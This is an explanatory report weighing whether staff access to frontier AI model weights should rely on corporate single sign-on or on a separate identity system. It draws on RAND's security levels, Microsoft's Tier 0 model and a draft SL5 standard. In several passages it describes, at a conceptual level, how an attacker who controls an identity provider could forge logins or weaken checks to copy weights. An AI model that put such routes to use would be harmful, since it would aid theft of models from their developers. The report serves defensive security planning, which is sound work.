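# Should access to frontier model weights rest on its own identity system, separate from corporate single sign-on?

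## How single sign-on works and why it matters for model weights

Single sign-on (SSO) lets an employee log in once, at a central service, and then open many applications. Most large companies use it for email, chat, source code and cloud accounts. It spares employees dozens of passwords and gives the company one place to require strong proof of identity and to lock out people who have left. RAND (2024), a study of how AI companies could protect their models from theft, lists SSO among the basic measures in the lowest of its five security levels.

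Single sign-on also concentrates power, because the central service confirms every user's identity. A person who takes control of it can usually act as any employee. This affects how companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable models of their time, design access to the models' weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. The small number of staff who can reach the weights could log in through the company-wide system, or through a second system with its own accounts, keys and administrators.

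### One login, step by step

Authentication means establishing who somebody is. Authorization means deciding what that person may do. A single login involves both, and different machines handle them.

Suppose an engineer wants to open a dashboard that controls jobs on a computing cluster. Her company has already created an account for her in its directory, the database of accounts, groups and permissions, and recorded there which hardware security key is hers. The dashboard's administrators have already configured it to accept logins from the company's identity provider, the system that checks who users are and confirms their identity to other systems. The provider signs its messages with a private key. The dashboard checks those signatures with the matching public key, which cannot be used to create them.

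The login then runs as follows:

1. The engineer opens the dashboard. It holds no password for her, so it redirects her browser to the identity provider.
2. The provider asks for proof, say a password and a touch of her security key, and compares the answer with what the directory holds.
3. The provider writes a short statement, in the jargon an "assertion": this is such-and-such a user, this provider vouches for her, she logged in at this time. The statement often lists the groups she belongs to. The provider signs it.
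4. The dashboard receives the statement, checks the signature against the public key, matches the statement to an account and admits her.
5. The dashboard works out what she may do, either from its own list of permissions or from the groups in the statement.

When she opens another application an hour later, the provider still has her session on record and skips the second step, which is why this is called single sign-on.

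Federation is when one system accepts another's signed statements about users. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US government's technical standard on the subject, describe it as a way for one issuer of credentials to serve many separately administered applications. It works equally well between two companies or within one. An application can also accept statements from more than one provider. NIST says such an application must always read a user's identifier together with the name of the provider that issued it, because two providers may use the same identifier, such as 4417, for different people.

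### What control of the provider gives an attacker

The dashboard never checks the engineer's password or security key during this sequence. It checks the provider's signature, and a valid signature proves only that somebody used the provider's key. Under NIST's *Common Federation Requirements*, the part of the standard that assigns the roles, the application relies on the provider to have authenticated the user, and on whoever runs the accounts to have checked her identity and to manage her account properly.

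An attacker who obtains that key can therefore forge a statement naming any employee, and every application that relies on the provider will accept it. Administrator rights are nearly as useful to an attacker. Without exploiting any flaw in the dashboard, an administrator can register a new security key on the engineer's account and log in as her, or add their own account to the group that has access.

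An application can keep its own list of who may do what, but this authorization check does little to limit the damage, because an attacker who controls the identity provider can impersonate someone on the list. A check that bypasses the provider does help, such as a certificate from a different authority on one particular machine, or a colleague's approval that another system verifies. Whoever controls the provider can usually act as anyone, and applications with such checks are the exception. AI companies face this danger in practice. *Claude Didn't Hack OpenAI. OpenAI's OpSec Did* (Trent, 2026) recounts how, in July 2026, outside researchers reached OpenAI's internal code through a weakness in a product login that employees also used, and reported what they found.

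### Who needs to reach the weights

Weights deserve separate treatment because they contain the result of nearly all the work that went into a model. A rival needs the training data, the algorithms and the computing power to reproduce them. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Someone who steals the weights needs only computers to run the model on and a description of its architecture, which RAND thought a thief might infer from the weights themselves. The developer's monitoring and usage restrictions no longer apply to the stolen copy.

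Companies already treat weights differently from their other secrets. Former and current staff quoted in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) complained that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI answered that its main code repository does not contain the weights, and that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls. Such controls still depend on some system to verify each user's identity.

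Several groups of staff work with the weights. Training engineers run the jobs that produce them and save intermediate copies. Inference engineers load them onto the machines that answer users' requests. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model as it runs, and sometimes examine the weights directly. Operations staff maintain these machines, and a machine's administrator can generally read whatever is on its disks, regardless of job title. RAND's list of places where weights need protection includes the training cluster, the research environment, the company's internal use of its models, the public-facing service, and any installation that another organization runs on its own premises.

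Most of these people need to use the weights but don't need to copy them. A researcher who sends a model a question gets back a few kilobytes of text, while the weights of a frontier model fill a terabyte or more, hundreds of millions of times as much. RAND observed that most uses do not require free read access to the full weights, and recommended software interfaces that let authorized staff run a model or perform other narrow operations on it while making the file hard to copy. Even through such an interface, an attacker can try to reconstruct or imitate a model by sending it a great many queries, and RAND included both methods in its catalogue of attacks.

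An impersonator who poses as a researcher behind a narrow interface can ask the model questions, but one who poses as the administrator of the machines behind that interface may be able to copy the weights file. The choice of identity system therefore matters most for the weight enclave (the isolated set of machines with direct access to protected weights) and for the fairly small group of people who administer it or can read from it.

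### Trust roots, Tier 0 and the clean source principle

A trust root is the key or authority that a system accepts without further proof. For the engineer's dashboard, it is the identity provider's public key. Instead of storing the key itself, an application often stores a web address where the provider publishes its current keys. NIST permits this, and it lets the provider replace a key without anyone having to reconfigure each application. But anyone who can change what appears at that address can choose which signatures the application will accept.

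Tier 0 consists of the accounts and systems that can take control of the whole identity system. The term comes from Microsoft, whose Active Directory is the directory on many company networks. Microsoft's *Tier model for partitioning administrative privileges* puts control of enterprise identities in tier 0, servers and applications in tier 1, and workstations in tier 2. It bars tier 0 administrators from logging on to lower-tier machines, because an attacker who has compromised a machine can steal the credentials of anyone who logs on to it.

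The boundary of Tier 0 is harder to define. In *What is Tier Zero*, a guide from the security firm SpecterOps, Knudsen, Shamir and Kohler (2023) criticized Microsoft's original definition for starting with "direct control" of identities and then switching to "direct or indirect" control without explaining either. They proposed a broader definition that covers the assets that control enterprise identities and everything the security of those assets depends on. Their example of a group called Backup Operators shows why people who make backups belong in Tier 0. To do their job, members can read every file on the directory's servers regardless of permissions, and they can use that access to extract the server's own credentials and take over the directory.

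Cloud directories have the same feature. TrustedSec, another security firm, counts nine administrator roles in Microsoft's cloud directory, Entra ID, as Tier 0, including the roles that manage applications and set the conditions for logging in. Microsoft now prefers the term "control plane", and its *Design an enterprise access architecture* warns that whoever compromises the control plane can often control everything else indirectly.

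Under the clean source principle, a system is only as trustworthy as everything that can control it. Microsoft's *Success criteria for privileged access strategy* bases this principle on the fact that control passes along a chain. If a directory server runs as a virtual machine, whoever controls the physical host can alter the server, and through it every account. The host therefore needs as much protection as the directory, even if nobody thinks of it as part of the identity system. Microsoft acknowledges that the principle is harder to apply than to state, because most large organizations have accumulated thousands of these control relationships, some of them circular.

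Knudsen and colleagues note that controlling something a system depends on does not always give full control of the system. A stolen password, for example, is of limited use against an account that also requires a hardware key, although the password still needs protecting. A system that holds model weights can therefore rely on the corporate login without giving access to whoever controls that login, provided that entry also requires something the corporate side cannot supply.

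If the weight enclave relies solely on the corporate identity provider to verify users, the clean source principle requires that provider, its administrators and the machines it runs on to be as secure as the enclave. A company can either raise the corporate system to that standard or remove the enclave's dependency on it.

### The range of designs

Several designs fall between full sharing and full separation. One uses a second tenant. A tenant is a customer's separate directory and settings inside a cloud identity service.

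| Design | How an engineer enters the weight enclave | What control of the corporate identity provider gives an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Same accounts | With her everyday account, which belongs to a permitted group | Entry as any permitted person |
| Separate administrator accounts in one directory | With a second account, reserved for this work, in the corporate directory | Entry as any permitted person, since one directory holds both accounts |
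| Separate tenant from the same vendor | With an account in a second cloud directory that has its own administrators | No direct entry, unless the second tenant accepts corporate accounts |
| Separate directory with one-way trust | With an account in the enclave's own directory, which the corporate side also accepts | No direct entry, as long as the enclave does not accept corporate accounts in return |
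| Separate system with no federation | With an account that no other system recognizes | No entry through the login |

The table concerns logins only. Somebody who controls the engineer's laptop, or the software that updates the enclave's machines, may not need one.

Separate administrator accounts are common advice. Microsoft staff recommend that people who run Active Directory have at least three: one for daily use, one for ordinary administration and one for Tier 0. Email and web browsing expose the everyday account to phishing and malware, but an attacker who captures it does not gain the privileges of the other two. All three accounts still belong to the same directory, so separating them does not protect against an attacker who has already reached Tier 0.

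Moving the accounts to a second tenant takes them out of the corporate directory, but both tenants still rely on the same vendor's software and staff. In *Defending Tier 0*, the security architect Naunheim calls this option a "Red Tenant" and contrasts it with isolation within a single tenant.

The benefit of one-way trust depends on its direction. If the corporate side accepts the enclave's accounts, an engineer can use her enclave account to read a corporate dashboard, and a compromise of the corporate directory opens nothing in the enclave. If the enclave accepts corporate accounts instead, most of the benefit is lost, because the enclave again admits anyone the corporate system authenticates. NIST similarly rates a login that passes through an intermediary no higher than the weakest part of the connection. A system with no federation avoids the issue, but somebody must enrol every new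 team member twice and, more importantly, remember to remove every leaver twice.

There are four main positions on these designs. Advocates of one hardened system would keep a single directory, give administrators separate accounts and devices, and concentrate the company's effort on defending that directory. Microsoft's *Establish a privileged access strategy* is close to this position, since it favors centralized control in the cloud. Advocates of full separation would give the enclave its own directory, keys, administrators and recovery procedures, so that someone who controlled the corporate login could not use it to reach the weights. Advocates of a middle position argue that a dedicated cloud tenant, with accounts created only there, provides most of that protection for much less work. The narrowest proposal would leave everyday logins unchanged and require independent proof of identity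 only from the people who approve a sensitive action, such as copying the weights out of the enclave.

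## What weight-security standards and AI companies say about identity

The five security levels that RAND published in 2024 are the closest thing AI companies have to a shared measure of how well they protect model weights. RAND interviewed 32 experts for the study, including 14 senior employees of frontier AI companies, and offers the levels as a way to calibrate security, not as a formal standard. Many of the measures in the levels concern how people log in. But the study does not specify whether staff with access to the weights should use the corporate identity provider, and its measures support conflicting answers.

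### Identity measures at each security level

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. RAND includes single sign-on at SL1 because a company with fewer ways to log in to its corporate systems has fewer places to defend. It also advises companies at SL1 and SL2 to use standard identity products unmodified, because a company with a modest security budget is more likely to add flaws than to fix them. From SL3 upward, it considers more in-house development worthwhile, as long as the work builds on established products. That would allow a purpose-built login for the weights, although a second login system is one more place to defend.

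SL2 adds hardware security keys for "sensitive interactions", which cover direct access to the weights, code that can reach them, and any settings that affect their security. An employee must use the key for each interaction, or at least use it again after a short interval such as 60 seconds. This requirement makes a stolen password nearly useless, but it protects much less against an attacker who controls the identity provider if that provider checks the key.

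SL3 is the first level that covers insiders, and at this level RAND limits how many people have access. At most 100 people may run arbitrary code on the weights through an interface that restricts output, at most 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 may make copies. Some of the experts insisted on a total in the low tens, while others thought cutting that far was unnecessary or infeasible. These limits count only people with formal permission. But an identity provider administrator who can log in as any of the 20 people allowed to make copies has much the same power as they do, so under the clean source principle the provider's administrators should be counted too.

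Output quotas have a similar weakness. In one example, RAND suggests allowing up to 50 approved researchers a gigabyte of output each per month. A thief with one account would need more than 80 years to extract a terabyte, but a thief who could log in as all 50 researchers could extract 600 gigabytes in a year. RAND also suggests capping total output at less than 1 percent of the weights' size per year, a limit that applies regardless of who is logged in.

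SL3 also requires dedicated devices. Machines that store the weights, or information critical to their security such as encryption keys, may not run less secure applications or serve other organizations. If the corporate provider's signature is enough to open the weights, its signing key arguably counts as such critical information. A commercial cloud identity service, which normally serves many customers from shared infrastructure, would then struggle to meet the requirement. RAND does not draw this conclusion. A separate RAND table of controls for model weights recommends restricting access by role and privilege but does not specify which identity system should verify the roles.

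RAND pairs each of the first four levels with a stage of the *Zero Trust Maturity Model* (2023), a guide from CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Measures that bear on identity | Independent security layers | CISA stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Single sign-on; a second login factor for sensitive access | None specified | Traditional |
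| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Hardware keys for sensitive interactions | None specified | Initial |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Dedicated devices; caps of 100, 50 and 20 people | Two | Advanced |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups | A delay of at least 24 hours on changes to the code that gives access to the weights | Four | Optimal |
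| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Completely isolated storage network; nobody works alone; no recovery of lost keys | Eight | None beyond Optimal |

### Whether two layers can share an identity provider

RAND's requirement for independent security layers comes closest to addressing whether weight access needs a second identity system. A layer counts as independent only if the security team believes it would hold after an attacker had completely defeated every other layer. Reviewers must test each layer separately, and if one fails, they must treat the whole system as having failed. The aim is to withstand an attacker who occasionally knows of a software flaw that nobody else has found.

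Suppose a company keeps its weights on a private network, in a storage service with its own list of permitted users, and both the network and the service rely on the corporate identity provider to verify logins. Under the definition, these count as one layer, because it assumes that the attacker has completely undermined the first layer, which would include the identity provider. The attacker could then forge a login to the storage service as well, although a flaw in the network software alone would leave that service intact. The definition does not mention identity providers, so this is an inference, but it is hard to see how two layers that accept logins vouched for by the same provider could count as separate.

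SL3 does not necessarily require two identity systems. A bandwidth limit built into the cabling checks nobody's identity and could serve as the second layer behind an ordinary corporate login. This approach is harder at the higher levels. Guards, bandwidth limits and chips that run only approved code can all work without the corporate login, provided that the company also administers them without it. A badge reader that takes names from the corporate directory fails when the directory does, and so does a code-signing service that engineers log in to with their everyday accounts. To reach eight layers with a single identity provider, a company would need at least seven that do not depend on it.

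The 24-hour delay at SL4 suggests that RAND considered impersonation. RAND describes it as a defense against an attacker who uses several employees' devices to propose a malicious change and approve it overnight. The delay gives other staff time to notice the change and block it.

### The case for integration in CISA's model

Zero trust is an approach to security in which a system does not trust users or devices merely because they are on the internal network. CISA's model describes progress toward it in five areas, including identity. One of the identity criteria covers "identity stores", which this report calls directories. An agency at the Traditional stage uses only directories that it runs itself. At the Initial stage it also uses directories hosted by others, with minimal integration between them. At the Advanced stage it begins to consolidate and integrate some of them, and at the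 Optimal stage it integrates them across all partners and environments "as appropriate". A company that follows RAND's benchmarks therefore starts bringing its directories together at SL3, the same level at which it must start keeping its layers of defense independent.

Some organizations treat these stages as a reason to have one directory. Microsoft's guidance on the identity-store criteria recommends consolidating on its own product, Entra ID. *Zero Trust Maturity Identity Pillar*, from CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, lists the same stages alongside a rule that each person who uses the agency's systems must have a single identity record.

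CISA's original wording leaves room for a separate identity system. It asks agencies to integrate identity stores "where appropriate", so that they know which identities exist and what each is responsible for. A weight enclave could do this by reporting its accounts to a central inventory while still refusing corporate logins. CISA also calls its maturity model a general guide, not a strict set of requirements, and aligns it with a single administrative domain or accreditation boundary (the limits of what one authority approves as secure). A company that drew a separate boundary around its enclave could apply the maturity model separately inside and outside it. CISA wrote the maturity model for federal agencies and only encourages private companies to use it (CISA, 2023).

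CISA's criterion on automation is harder to reconcile with a separate directory. At the Optimal stage, software creates, changes and disables all identities with "full integration across all environments". If corporate software can create accounts in the enclave, whoever controls that software can give themselves one, despite the separate directory. The conflict is milder at the Advanced stage, where agencies still manage privileged users by hand. At SL4, a company could let corporate software disable enclave accounts but never create them, so that departing staff still lose access promptly. This would fall short of CISA's literal wording, but RAND accepts that a company may reach the same goal in a slightly different way.

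### The SL5 Standard

In 2024 RAND judged that Security Level 5 (SL5) was not yet achievable. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project that brings together AI companies, security specialists and data-center operators, wants to make it achievable by 2028 or 2029. According to the group's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice at frontier AI companies falls short of that level. Version 0.1 of its standard, published in March 2026 as *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues), assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and a budget of up to $1 billion.

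The draft puts all model development on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to outside networks. It can link several sites, including remote offices, over encrypted connections, but everywhere staff can use it must be physically hardened to standards adapted from US government rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence. Within the network, each weight enclave sits in a single facility. Only tested and signed code may run in an enclave, and a physical limit on outgoing bandwidth is meant to prevent theft of the weights even if other defenses fail. Researchers and AI models can test new code in confined environments elsewhere on the air-gapped network.

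An air-gapped network cannot reach an outside corporate provider at login, so it needs its own identity system. That system would not be independent if staff regularly copied the corporate directory onto the network, because they would copy any account an attacker had added. The air gap also leaves open how to separate the enclaves from the larger network around them. Many people on that network would not need access to the weights, and a single directory for the whole network would give its administrators power over the enclaves too.

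The draft's section on identification and authentication contains one control, which covers AI accelerators, the specialized chips that train and run models. Each chip must prove its identity with cryptographic keys anchored in its own hardware. Chips that work together must authenticate one another before they exchange data, without relying on the computers that house them. In effect, Thiergart and colleagues give the chips a basis for trust separate from the machines around them, but the section has no corresponding rule for engineers.

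The draft's scope largely explains the gap. It supplements NIST's catalog of security controls and covers only requirements that companies must plan years ahead, such as buildings, hardware and workforce. A company can set up a directory much faster than it can build a shielded data center. The complete version will build on Impact Level 6, which the *SL5 Control Catalog*, a prototype guide to the controls, describes as the US Defense Department's standard for cloud providers that handle secret information. Impact Level 6 draws on the same NIST catalog, which includes controls for authenticating people, so most rules for staff logins should come from that baseline. The June 4 update of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) lists 43 controls in ten families. It still focuses on long-term planning and leaves the detailed Impact Level 6 mapping for future revisions.

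Other parts of the March draft do limit what an impersonator could do. Two people must authorize critical operations on the weights. Only staff with the highest of five internal clearances may enter the protected areas unescorted, and two authorized people must be present at all times. An attacker with a forged login would therefore also need someone inside the building. For links between sites, Thiergart and colleagues require two encryption devices in series from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. Advocates of a second identity system apply the same reasoning to logins.

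### What is known about the companies

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge contributions from Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, OpenAI's chief information security officer and a former chief information security officer of Google DeepMind. They note that being listed does not necessarily mean endorsing the whole document. The listing is also not evidence that any of the three companies has adopted the design.

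Anthropic's August 2026 risk report acknowledged that its existing measures were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against government-backed hackers using advanced techniques, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026). Both this general acknowledgment and OpenAI's statement that it keeps weights out of its main code repository are compatible with any of the identity designs described earlier.

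Outside assessments of Anthropic's and OpenAI's security became public on December 4, 2026, when the Financial Times reported that both companies remained vulnerable to state hackers. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) recounts that two of the newspaper's sources, both unnamed, placed the companies at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" (quoted in Mehta).

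These ratings reflect overall security but are only weak evidence about identity. SL3 comprises dozens of measures, so a company with an excellent identity system could still miss it because 150 people have broad access to the weights or because nobody sweeps its data centers for hidden devices. Another company could meet nearly all of SL3 and still let employees open the weight enclave with their corporate login.

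Mehta reports that Rosen said the companies would need to isolate their systems from external networks, strengthen supply-chain controls and restrict employees' access to sensitive information. Mehta notes that these steps could slow the development of new models. Full isolation would cut the weights off from any cloud-hosted identity provider, so a company that relied on one would have to build a local login for the people who still needed access.

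## The case for one hardened identity system

An AI company could study these standards and still decide against a second login system. Many security architects would advise it to keep the staff who work with model weights in the corporate directory and focus on making that directory very hard to subvert. They worry most about ordinary lapses, such as an account nobody closed, an application that still accepts a password alone, or an alert sent to a team that wasn't watching. Every additional identity system is another place for these lapses to happen.

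### The argument for consolidation

The US government made consolidation its policy in 2022. Shalanda Young, then acting director of the White House budget office, ordered federal agencies to move toward zero trust by late 2024 and to reduce their login systems to "as few agency-managed identity authentication systems as practicable" (Young, 2022, *Moving the U.S. Government Toward Zero Trust Cybersecurity Principles*).

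One of her arguments was that a large agency can promptly disable the accounts of people who leave only if it consolidates its logins. When the personnel office records a departure, the directory disables one account, and every application that relies on it refuses the next login. If the weight enclave has its own directory, somebody must remember to close a second account, which may be able to read the weights. A one-way feed that can only disable enclave accounts would remove much of this risk, though someone would have to build it and check that it still works.

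Consolidation also makes rules easier to enforce. A company that wants to stop accepting login codes sent by text message can change one setting at the identity provider. It would have to change any system with its own login separately, and might not do so.

Advocates also want one complete record of what each person does. An email login from an unfamiliar country may mean little, but it matters a great deal if the same person opens the weight enclave ten minutes later. Microsoft (2026) argues in its annual *Digital Defense Report* that combining data from devices, logins, networks and applications can reveal attacks that no single source would show. This is a good argument for a central log. It is weaker support for a central directory, because an enclave with its own accounts can send its records to the same monitoring team, provided that someone maintains a list matching enclave accounts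 to employees.

For a small security team, the most persuasive argument is usually that it lacks the experts to run two identity systems well. Few engineers know an identity provider well enough to notice a dangerous setting among thousands of harmless ones. A second system needs its own updates, backups and on-call staff, and the same few experts would have to run both or leave one to less experienced colleagues. If the second system were neglected, it could be easier to break into than the corporate one it replaced.

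A related claim is that fewer logins mean fewer places to attack. This holds only if either of two logins would open the weights. If the enclave accepts only its own accounts, there is still just one login to attack, and the choice depends on which of the two systems the company would defend better.

### A request to copy weights

Suppose an inference engineer needs to copy a new model's weights from the training cluster to the machines that will serve it to customers. She uses her company's single identity provider, which the company's security team has hardened along the lines Young and Microsoft recommend.

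The provider first asks for her hardware security key. The device signs a random challenge from the provider, together with the web address her browser is visiting, using a private key that never leaves the device. If an attacker has lured her to a copy of the login page, the signature is tied to the wrong address and the real provider rejects it. One-time codes and phone prompts aren't tied to the address. Young warned that attackers can trick users into handing over a code or approving a prompt, and can automate the whole attack cheaply, so she told agencies to stop accepting both methods for routine staff logins. The hardware key defeats password guessing, stolen passwords and nearly all phishing.

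The provider then checks that she is using a laptop the company manages, with current software and working malware protection. This stops an attacker who tries to log in from their own computer. It also makes the security key harder to undermine. *An Analysis of Attack Vectors Against FIDO2 Authentication* (Berladskyy and Aßmuth, 2026) demonstrates two attacks on passkeys, the type of credential that such keys hold. In one, a corrupted authenticator generated cryptographic keys that the attacker already knew. In the other, the attacker altered the list of certificate authorities that the victim's browser trusted, so that a fake website passed as the real one. Both attacks require tampering with the user's equipment beforehand, and the paper concludes that passkeys' resistance to phishing largely holds. A company can make such tampering harder by issuing the security keys itself and locking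 down its laptops. The security firm Cisco Talos also recommends strictly controlling the enrolment of new login devices.

After logging in, the engineer still cannot copy anything. Her account is eligible for the role that permits copying, but she must request it and give a reason, and she receives it for only an hour. If she needs the role for two hours a week, her account can copy weights about 1 percent of the time. An attacker who takes over the account must either wait for one of those hours or request the role, and the security team can notice the request.

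When she starts the copy, the provider requires her to touch the key again, which protects against stolen sessions. After a login, the browser stores a token that spares the user from logging in again, and anyone who copies the token can use her session without her password or key. Microsoft (2025), in the previous edition of its report, described a rapid rise in malware that collects such tokens along with passwords. A thief with only the token cannot produce the second touch. Microsoft's guidance adds a check that rejects a stolen token almost immediately if somebody uses it from outside the company's approved network. Neither measure reliably stops malware running on the engineer's own laptop, because it can wait for her to touch the key and then act within her session.

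A central log also records the login, the state of the laptop, the role request, the second touch and the size of the copy. Logging doesn't block anything by itself, but it may reveal malware on her laptop, for example if the copy goes to a machine that has never served a model.

### Evidence that these measures work

The largest study of business accounts, by Microsoft staff, is *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023). It examined accounts in Microsoft's cloud directory that had shown suspicious activity between April and September 2022. Multifactor authentication (MFA) requires a second proof of identity, such as a code or a hardware key, in addition to a password. Specialists reviewed a sample of sessions by hand and confirmed 1,525 compromised accounts with MFA and 15,195 without it.

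Many break-ins go unnoticed, so the researchers used random samples of all accounts to estimate how many the reviews had missed, then scaled up the counts. They estimated that attackers had compromised 0.0079 percent of accounts with MFA and 1.0071 percent of those without, a 99.22 percent reduction in risk. The result depends heavily on this scaling. The published figures imply that the two groups were roughly equal in size, so the raw counts alone would suggest a reduction of about 90 percent.

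A second test in the same study avoids this problem. Meyer and colleagues found 7,861 accounts, out of 128,000 with leaked passwords, that had MFA and that attackers had tried to enter with the leaked password. MFA stopped 98.6 percent of these attempts, leaving about 113 successful break-ins. Text-message codes failed 1.66 percent of the time and Microsoft's authenticator app about 1 percent. The study gives no separate result for hardware keys, which should do better against phishing.

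These figures mostly describe unsophisticated attacks. More than 97 percent of identity attacks involve guessing passwords in bulk, according to Help Net Security's *What Microsoft's 2025 report reveals about the new rules of engagement*. An attacker who wants a frontier model's weights would pick specific employees and study them. In a 2019 Google study of consumer accounts, which Meyer and colleagues cite, extra login checks stopped every automated attack but only 76 percent of targeted ones.

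MFA also appears to benefit whole organizations less than single accounts. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), a review of 18 studies, describes a 2023 analysis in which the insurance broker Marsh compared companies' answers about their security with their insurance claims. MFA ranked last of 11 measures, scoring 1.44 on a scale where a higher number means a larger reduction in claims. Control of privileged accounts scored 2.92, and the removal of unnecessary features and access ("hardening") scored 5.58. Logging and monitoring ranked fourth. Possible explanations in the review include inconsistent use of MFA and, at large companies, attackers who can get around it. Marsh also tested each measure separately, so a company's general competence could account for some of the differences.

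Marsh's 2025 analysis covered 12 measures and again compared self-assessments with claims. Insurance Business' *Incident response planning linked to fewer cyber insurance claims* reports that logging and monitoring was among the three measures most strongly associated with fewer breach claims. Marsh also found that companies with phishing-resistant MFA were 9 percent less likely to have a breach than companies with weaker forms, though this difference is modest and only a correlation.

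None of these studies compares companies that have one identity system with companies that have two, but some evidence points toward consolidation. The 2024 review cites an IBM study in which complex systems raised the cost of a breach more than any other factor. Research and academic institutions accounted for 39 percent of the identity compromises that Microsoft observed in the first half of 2025. Microsoft says they are exposed to password attacks partly because their IT is decentralized and their use of MFA is patchy. But universities also have open networks and a high turnover of users, so decentralization may explain only part of their exposure.

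Coverage matters, and one well-run identity system can achieve very high coverage. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports that phishing-resistant MFA protects 99.97 percent of the company's user-device combinations. An enclave with a hundred users could reach full coverage more easily, so the need for coverage can also favor a small separate system.

### An attacker who administers the provider

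The main objection to the single system is that all of the engineer's login checks are settings that the identity provider's administrators can change. Besides impersonating her, an attacker with an administrator's powers could exempt an unmanaged laptop from the device check, give her account the copying role permanently and switch off the second touch. They could also stop the provider from sending records to the central log.

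Defenders of the single system reply that a company can make such an attack very difficult. They would first shrink Tier 0, so that only a handful of people held its powers, for short periods, and used them only from computers reserved for that purpose. Microsoft advises against copying privileged accounts from a company's on-premises directory into its cloud directory, because an attacker who controlled the first would then automatically gain administrator accounts in the second. The security team would also treat any unexpected use of a Tier 0 account as an emergency.

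They would then put the provider's own settings under change control. The company keeps the approved settings in a file. To change one, an administrator proposes an edit, a second administrator reviews it, and software applies it after a delay, perhaps the same 24 hours as in RAND's SL4. In normal operation no person can alter the live settings directly. Another program compares the live settings with the file every few minutes, reverses any difference and raises an alarm. Microsoft recommends this kind of "drift detection" for every tenant, and says that in its own experience security foundations last only if they are checked continuously.

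This protects well against an attacker who has captured one administrator's account, and against a single dishonest administrator. Either would need a colleague's approval to weaken the rules and would have to go unnoticed during the delay.

The reply is weaker where the safeguards themselves depend on the provider. If administrators log in to the review system through the corporate provider, an attacker who can forge logins can propose a change as one administrator and approve it as another. The software that applies the changes needs Tier 0 privileges, so anyone who controls it can skip the review. An attacker who steals the provider's signing key can forge a statement that the engineer has just logged in with her key from a healthy laptop, without changing any settings or leaving a record in the provider's log. A careful team could catch the forgery by looking for enclave logins with no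 matching entry in that log, but only after the attacker was inside.

Whether monitoring the identity provider catches an intruder soon enough depends on how fast the weights can be copied out. Over an ordinary data-center connection of 10 gigabits per second, a terabyte takes about 13 minutes to copy. If the enclave physically limits outgoing data so that the same copy would take months, the security team has time to investigate. Monitoring therefore protects weights much better when the company also has a physical limit that no login can override.

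A company can also shrink Tier 0 only so far in a directory that serves everyone. Young wanted identity systems to draw on personnel, contract and security-clearance records, and to connect to as many applications as possible. Those connections make consolidation useful, but under the clean source principle, the company must also defend any connection that can change accounts or permissions. Microsoft has removed 1.4 million unused applications, according to its progress report, which gives an idea of the upkeep. Emergency access needs the same attention because account recovery can bypass the normal login, as Young warned. She called for demanding checks, such as verification in person.

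A single hardened system is therefore a reasonable choice for a company that mainly fears criminals, phishing and individual insiders, especially if it could not staff a second one. It is a much weaker choice against a state that can spend years trying to reach the identity provider's signing key or the vendor that runs the provider. To close that gap, the company would need keys that the provider's administrators cannot replace, and would have to use them to verify at least the approvals for changing the provider and for copying weights. It could still keep a single directory, but those keys would be a second root of trust.

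## The case for a second identity system with its own trust roots

Advocates of full separation would give the weight enclave its own identity plane, meaning everything that determines who can log in to it, rather than just a few independent keys. Their best argument is that the corporate login is hard to defend because it has to do so much, while the enclave's login would do very little.

### Why a small system is easier to defend

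Corporate SSO has to serve everyone who works for the company, including new hires on their first morning, contractors who stay for six weeks and salespeople working from hotels. It connects to hundreds of applications, many of them run by outside vendors, and its login page usually has to be on the internet. The security team can reduce this exposure, but most of it comes from functions the company needs.

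A separate identity system for the weight enclave could serve very few people. RAND's limits for SL3 allow 50 people to work with the weights directly and 20 to make copies. With administrators, the directory might hold 80 accounts. It would only need to control access to the enclave's own machines, so no vendor's application would need to connect to it and its login page could stay off the internet. If two or three people joined or left in a typical month, an administrator could enrol each newcomer in person while a colleague checked the work.

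The company could also impose rules on this group that would be too burdensome to impose on all 5,000 employees. It could require these 80 people to log in only from two particular rooms, and make anyone who loses a security key wait a day until two colleagues can confirm who they are. These rules would be especially tolerable if many of the 80 need the enclave only on some days.

A small system is also much easier to watch. Suppose those 5,000 employees each log in ten times a day, and one legitimate login in a thousand sets off an alarm. The security team then gets 50 false alarms a day and will probably start to skim them. If the 80 enclave users each log in twice a day, the same error rate produces about one false alarm every six days. Somebody can investigate that properly, or read all 160 log entries each afternoon.

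Separation also helps after a break-in. An attacker who has taken over the corporate directory must still break into the enclave separately, and may be detected while trying. The company can rebuild the corporate directory without having to treat every account with access to the weights as compromised.

### What the company must separate

A second login page achieves little by itself. Under the clean source principle, one shared component can undo the rest of the work.

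| Component | What an attacker who controls the corporate side could do if both systems shared it | What separation requires |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Enter the enclave through a permitted person's everyday account | Accounts that exist only in the enclave's directory, with their own security keys |
| Directory | Create an account, or add an existing one to a permitted group | A database that neither copies from the corporate directory nor trusts it |
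| Signing keys | Forge a login for any permitted person | Keys that never leave the enclave's own hardware |
| Administrators | Use an administrator's corporate account to change the enclave's settings | Administrator rights that depend only on enclave credentials |
| Workstations | Wait on an infected laptop for a genuine login, then act within that session | Computers that corporate software does not manage |
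| Recovery | Report a lost key and persuade the corporate help desk to register a new one | A procedure that the corporate help desk can neither start nor finish |
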